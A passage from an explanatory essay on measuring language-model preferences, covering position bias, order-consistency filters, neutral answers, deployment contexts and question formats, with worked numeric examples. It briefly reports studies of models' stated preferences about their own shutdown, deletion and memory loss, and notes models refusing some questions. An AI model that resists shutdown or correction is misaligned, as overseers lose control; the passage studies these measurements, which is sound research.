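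The overall proportion of people who prefer to share their data is therefore between 40%, if nobody in the other group does, and 65%, if everyone in it does. To narrow this range, a researcher has to know how the two groups differ, and Goldin and Reck warn that they often will. In their data on workplace pensions, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want to enrol, so an estimate based only on the consistent employees would have been too low.

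A researcher can ask a language model about the same pair in both orders, in separate conversations, and see directly which choices are consistent. Goldin and Reck usually have only one choice from each person, so they must infer how many people choose consistently.

The difference between the groups is a bigger problem for language models, because the near-tie view implies that there is one. If the discarded pairs are those with small value gaps, the remaining pairs can't be a representative sample. For example, suppose a model's value gaps in favour of model-written text follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and its position bias is 2. The model prefers the model-written text in 69% of all pairs. At temperature zero, the two-order filter keeps 38% of pairs, and the model prefers the model-written text in 82% of those, compared with 61% of the discarded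 pairs. Averaging all the answers over both orders gives 62%, so here averaging understates the true rate of 69% and filtering overstates it.

Consistent choices can also fail to reflect preferences. Goldin and Reck's assumption fails if a second bias affects choices in the same way under every frame observed. For example, if a researcher reverses the order of the options but each option keeps its letter, a model biased towards one letter could choose the same option both times. That choice would pass the order filter and look like a firm preference.

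### One hundred pairs with forty flips

Suppose a researcher shows a model 100 pairs of descriptions, each with one written by a person and one by a model, in both orders at temperature zero. The model picks the model-written text both times in 45 pairs and the human-written text both times in 15. In the other 40, it picks whichever comes first.

The model chose the model-written text in 75% of the 60 consistent pairs. The figure falls to 65% over all 200 answers because each of the 40 flipped pairs adds one choice to each side. The model could really prefer the model-written text in anywhere from 45 to 85 pairs, depending on its preferences in the 40 that flipped. Goldin and Reck's method gives the same limits, which assume that the 60 consistent choices reflect real preferences.

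In the 40 pairs that flipped, the position bias outweighed any preference the model had. This doesn't mean that the model was indifferent, or that 75% of the hidden preferences would go the same way as the visible ones. If the position bias is 0.2 in log-odds, all 40 pairs are close to ties, but if it is 4, the model may have strong preferences in some of them.

Some conclusions hold whatever the size of the bias. The model prefers the model-written text in most pairs unless at least 35 of the 40 hidden cases fail to favour that text. For the model to prefer it in three-quarters of pairs, 30 of the 40 would have to favour it, and the filtered data provide no evidence that they do.

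If all 40 flips favor the first option, that suggests a steady position bias. If 20 favor the first and 20 favor the last, the bias might change direction from pair to pair. That split could also be ordinary randomness if the model was sampled only once per order at a nonzero temperature.

### What a fair report includes

A report on confident choices should give the exact filter, say whether the researcher chose it before seeing the results, and state the share of pairs it removed for each model. Readers need that share because it can differ widely between models. For example, 81% of GPT-5.5's image verdicts remained after filtering, compared with 31% of Qwen3.5-Plus's. Filtering also removes different pairs for different models, so a fair comparison should include the pairs that remain for all of them.

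A study that discards order-sensitive pairs should report them separately. *What Proves You Wrong* does this, and it counts each pair once because counting the two orders as independent observations would double the apparent sample size. A researcher could also report how many flips favored the first position and how many the last, how often answers changed when the same prompt was repeated, and how far the conclusion could shift if all the discarded pairs went one way or the other.

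Any claim that the surviving choices are coherent also needs a test that the filter doesn't guarantee they will pass, reported alongside the random baseline. A transitivity test needs to include the number of triples that kept all three pairs. If 60% of pairs survive at random, only about 22% of triples keep all three, so a low count of cycles may only mean that few triples were left to check.

A fair summary of the 100 pairs above is that the model chose the model-written text in both orders in 45 pairs and the human-written text in both orders in 15, and that its choice changed with the order in the other 40. "The model prefers model-written text 75% of the time" describes only the 60 pairs with consistent choices and leaves out the other 40.

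## Neutral options and changed contexts as further tests

A choice that stays the same when the options swap places may still depend on how the researcher asked for it. A forced choice gives an indifferent model no way to show that it is indifferent, so researchers can add a neutral answer and count how often the model uses it. They can also keep both options and change the setting, for example by asking the model to choose while it writes a news article.

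### Lives in 11 countries

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this hierarchy came from the lack of a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, for all 55 pairs of 11 countries. Each pair appeared in both orders, three times, at temperature 1.

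GPT-4o chose "No preference" in all 330 answers when that was the midpoint of a five-point scale from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B". On a four-point scale without the midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others.

Simple positional tie-breaking can't have produced that hierarchy. Every country appeared equally often as Option A and Option B, so if GPT-4o had always answered "somewhat prefer Option A", every country would have averaged 0.50 on Khan and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, just as with the neutral answer.

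Chance could explain a small difference between the countries' scores. Each score averages 60 answers, and if GPT-4o had picked between the two middle ratings at random, the highest and lowest of the 11 scores would typically differ by about 0.07. But the forced answers probably do depend on the country, because a similar pattern appears in other models. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* also used forced choices and found that models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe.

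### Indifference, a trained answer or a small lean

Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o consistently indicates that it values the options equally when it can, and that its forced answers result largely from the format. Forced answers can follow content even when nothing depends on them. Alonso (2026) had 42 models choose between arbitrary pairs of words. The models picked the first word 60.4% of the time, but with both orders combined they also picked "sweet" over "bitter" 90.6% of the time and "quiet" over "loud" 87.1% of the time. A model that has to choose between two lives it values equally might likewise follow an association with the countries' names. It would then be breaking the tie by content instead of position, so averaging over both orders wouldn't remove the effect.

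Another possibility is that training taught GPT-4o to say that lives are equal, and that this statement hides a real preference. All 330 answers were neutral, which fits this explanation. The true rate of other answers is therefore probably below 1%. A model that weighed up each pair and found it close should occasionally have answered "somewhat prefer". However, a firm rule that all lives count equally would also produce uniform answers, as it would in a person who sincerely held it.

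The results from the two scales may not conflict. If GPT-4o answers "No preference" whenever the value gap is below 1, and no gap between countries exceeds 0.5, the five-point scale will show no preference between countries. A forced choice at a gap of 0.5 and a temperature of 1 will still favour one country 62% of the time, ignoring position effects. Mazeika and colleagues' method can make this small preference look large. When the value of saving N lives rises as k ln N, a gap of g between two countries makes one life in the favoured country worth e^(g/k) lives in the other. With g and k both at 0.5, that is 2.7 lives. The ratio is large partly because the model responds weakly to the number of lives.

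Comparing unequal numbers of lives would help separate these possibilities. If GPT-4o treats all lives as equal, it should prefer saving two people to saving one, whatever their countries. If the exchange rates describe its values, it should choose the neutral answer when the numbers match the exchange rate, not when comparing one life with one life. Khan and colleagues tested only one life against one life. Their neutral answer was also always number 3, in the middle of the scale, so GPT-4o may have chosen it partly for its position or number. Including a few pairs with one obviously better option would have shown whether GPT-4o ever moved away from the middle.

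The same method would test the tie-breaking view directly. In Mazeika and colleagues' example, order decided GPT-4o's choice between a car and 3,000 dollars, but not when the amount was 1,000 or 10,000 dollars. If order effects reflect indifference, adding a neutral answer should produce "No preference" at the amounts where order decides and almost nowhere else. If GPT-4o instead picks the car over 2,500 dollars when "No preference" is available, but picks the money in a forced choice that lists it first, order is overriding a stated preference.

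Neutral answers show what a model says about its preferences, and its behaviour in other tasks provides a separate check. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) measured five models' preferences between outside entities and tested whether these affected ordinary tasks. Without being told to act on their preferences, all five models gave donation advice that matched them and more often refused requests about entities they liked less. Effects on the accuracy of their answers were small and mixed. So at least some expressed preferences carry over to behaviour, though this doesn't show that GPT-4o's ranking of countries does.

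### The same choice inside a writing task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the options the same and changed what they call the deployment context, the larger task the model is doing when it chooses. The five contexts were a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a neutral version with only the question. One line before the options named the task, and another after them told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing.

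In the first experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two had more objective answers, such as which has the higher life expectancy. Each model compared every pair 20 times in each context, in both orders each time. Trhlik and colleagues then tested whether two contexts led to different choices. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded prompts and at other temperatures, which gives a baseline for how much its choices vary anyway.

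| What changed | Tests with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |

Chance alone would give about 5%. Across all five models, the figure for context was also 37%, ranging from 25% for Llama-3.1-8B to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These tests used only the cases in which a model picked the same country in both orders, about 80% of the total. Under the additive model, this filter removes a constant position bias completely when the answers are sampled. The odds of choosing a are e^((g + β)/T) when a comes first and e^((g − β)/T) when it comes second. The chance that both answers are a, divided by the chance that both are b, is the product of those odds:

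e^((g + β)/T) × e^((g − β)/T) = e^(2g/T)

The bias β drops out of this ratio, so a context that only strengthened the pull towards the first-listed option wouldn't change it. If the additive model is roughly right, the contexts changed the value gaps.

The second experiment used 50 of the outcomes used to support claims about model values, including money, human lives, animal welfare and the model's own shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstone model to each context. The rankings were similar overall, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other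 three contexts.

Exchange rates varied more across contexts. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one fitted value by the other in each of the five contexts, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. The typical difference between two contexts, as opposed to the two extremes, was a factor of 1.55.

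The figure of 2.47 is weaker evidence than the country results. The largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed, and the checks on wording and temperature covered only the countries. A change in position bias could also move the exchange rates, because the fit pools the two orders. Suppose two outcomes are worth 1 and 4 in log-odds compared with no change, a ratio of 4. If the position bias is 3 in the same units, the pooled choices between each outcome and no change give log-odds of 0.20 and 1.86, a ratio of about 9, even though the values are the same. Fitting a position term in every context would show how much of the shift comes from changes in position bias.

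### Why stability under reordering is not enough

The two-order test compares a model's value gap with its position bias in a single prompt, so it can't show that the gap would be the same in a different prompt. Suppose the gap is 3 in favour of a when the model writes a school essay and 3 in favour of b when it writes a video script, with a position bias of 0.2 in both. The model easily passes the two-order test in each context, but its preference reverses between them.

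Filters based on order consistency have the same limit. They remove pairs in which position outweighs the value gap, but keep pairs in which the task determines that gap.

A shift between contexts is less clear evidence against a stable preference. The instruction in the Reddit context was to write a post and state which country the model preferred. A person with fixed tastes might also write different things in a school essay and a Reddit post, because readers expect different things. Trhlik and colleagues admit that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user wants. A change in what the model infers explains the results less well for life expectancy, where a Reddit post shouldn't change the answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, six of the ten pairs of contexts differed significantly even on that question. Those differences may have been small,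 though, because the average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries moved by only 0.4 places on the objective questions, compared with 1.9 on the subjective ones.

Evidence also suggests that shifting choices can come from a shared internal process. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained linear probes on the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which tasks they would choose. The probes identified a direction in the activations that tracked the models' preferences as they changed across prompts and situations. If the same direction keeps predicting a model's choices as its preferences change, it makes more sense to say that the model has a preference in each context than that it has none.

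### Strong and weak preferences

Nottingham's *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* quotes terms that the researcher Daniel Paleka has suggested for this difference. Strong preferences "persist across reasonable variations in context, wording, and framing". Weak preferences are statistical tendencies that appear in the average of many trials but flip under different conditions.

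A preference is weak in this sense if it reverses between contexts, whatever the size of the value gap. The model in the last example has a gap of 3 in each context, so at a temperature of 1 it picks its preferred option about 95% of the time, but its preference is weak because that option changes with the context. A model that picks option a 60% of the time in every context has a strong preference despite its small value gap. Near-ties are still likely to be weak, since little is needed to flip them. The colour preferences that Yin and colleagues call fragile are also weak in Paleka's sense, at least at temperature zero, where a change of order is enough to reverse the answer.

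The definition of a strong preference depends on which variations are reasonable. A change of order is clearly not a good reason to change an answer. A different deployment context is more debatable, and stating what happens to the person who isn't saved arguably changes the options. Researchers therefore have to list the variations before calling a preference strong.

Nottingham concludes more broadly that utility functions are not a helpful way to describe language models. One reason given is that the same prompt can produce different answers, but random utility models already allow for that. Dependence on context is the better reason, because values fitted in one setting are of little use if they predict nothing in another. Trhlik and colleagues' results only partly support the argument from context. The 0.96 correlation means that a ranking from one context predicts the broad order in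 the others, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a nuclear war, but it is much less reliable for close comparisons and exchange rates.

### Five formats for the same outcomes

A researcher can also keep the outcomes and change the type of question. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, to eight models in five formats:

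- a forced choice in Mazeika and colleagues' wording
- a prediction of what the model would choose
- a direct request for an exchange rate
- a points game in which the highest score carries a cost graded in numbers
- the same game with the cost graded in words

Hung then measured how much the differences between models persisted when the format changed. If they persist, a model that objects to shutdown more than another in a forced choice should also do so in the game. But 87.6% of the variation between models' rankings changed with the format. In simulated data with no effect of format, the changing share averaged 27.8%, so noise explains only part of the result. The estimate covers five models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too few usable answers.

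The 87.6% leaves out whatever the models have in common. If all of them put free time above deletion in every format, that agreement wouldn't count towards either share. In Hung's figures, the common ranking was also unstable, since about 62% of the variation in it changed with the format.

Forced choice and self-prediction gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two versions of the game correlated at 0.86. Forced choice correlated with the game at 0.01 when costs were given in numbers and at −0.29 when they were given in words. With only 15 outcomes, −0.29 is indistinguishable from zero. Hung also warns that it could have come out negative because the verbal scale ran in the wrong direction.

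These formats may not measure the same thing, however. In the games, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the prompt says that its goal is to maximise them. Picking 3 also brings a negative consequence, such as being shut down. A model that always picks 3 may not mind being shut down, or it may be following the instruction. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used this game on eight models with six kinds of consequence. They found coherent trade-offs in 5 of the 48 combinations and no detectable trade-off in 26. In those 26, the stated consequence didn't affect the choice, but the model may still have had a preference about it.

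A smaller change of format affects preferences less. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* compared free-text answers with a format that forced GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick one of two tasks. The same tasks rated above or below doing nothing in both formats, but the size of the ratings often differed substantially. In free text, both models frequently refused to choose between two tasks they disliked.

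Refusal is another way of not choosing, and its rate also depends on the format. In Hung's study, 92.3% of answers were usable when the game described costs in words, but only 71.9% were when the model had to give an exchange rate. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of all the questions, and every exchange rate it gave was exactly zero. A study that drops refusals measures the model's preferences only on the questions it answered.

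### Reasoning before the answer

Most of the order effects in earlier sections come from models that had to answer immediately. Evidence on whether reasoning first would reduce these effects is still limited and mixed. In the studies described earlier, step-by-step prompts made exam answers less sensitive to position, but reasoning increased the estimated bias of four small models choosing between portfolios.

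In a third comparison, by Trhlik and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B picked the same country in both orders 81.6% of the time when it reasoned first and 87.7% of the time when it answered immediately. Reasoning made its answers less consistent, but not necessarily more biased by position. If the model picked one country 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, whatever the order, two separate answers would differ 18% of the time by chance, close to the 18.4% observed with reasoning. The direction of the disagreements would show whether position played a part.

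Reasoning can also change the difference in value between options. If it brings the exchange rates between lives closer to one to one, as Mazeika said, more of those comparisons become near-ties. Order could then decide more of them, even if the position bias stays the same or shrinks somewhat.

Trhlik and colleagues found larger differences between contexts with reasoning than without it. The median exchange rate for Qwen3-30B changed by a factor of 1.36 without reasoning and 2.33 with it, though the paper compares the 1.36 with the average for all five models, 2.47. Part of the difference may come from the prompts. In the matching test on countries, the prompt without reasoning omitted the final instruction to write the post or essay, so it set the context less firmly.

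Khan and colleagues found that asking models for two or three sentences of reasons significantly changed their ratings of job applicants' cover letters on three of six cultural dimensions. But the template put the rating before the reasons, so the models may have chosen a rating first and explained it afterwards. Hung left reasoning on for all eight models, and the rankings from forced choice were still unrelated to those from the games.
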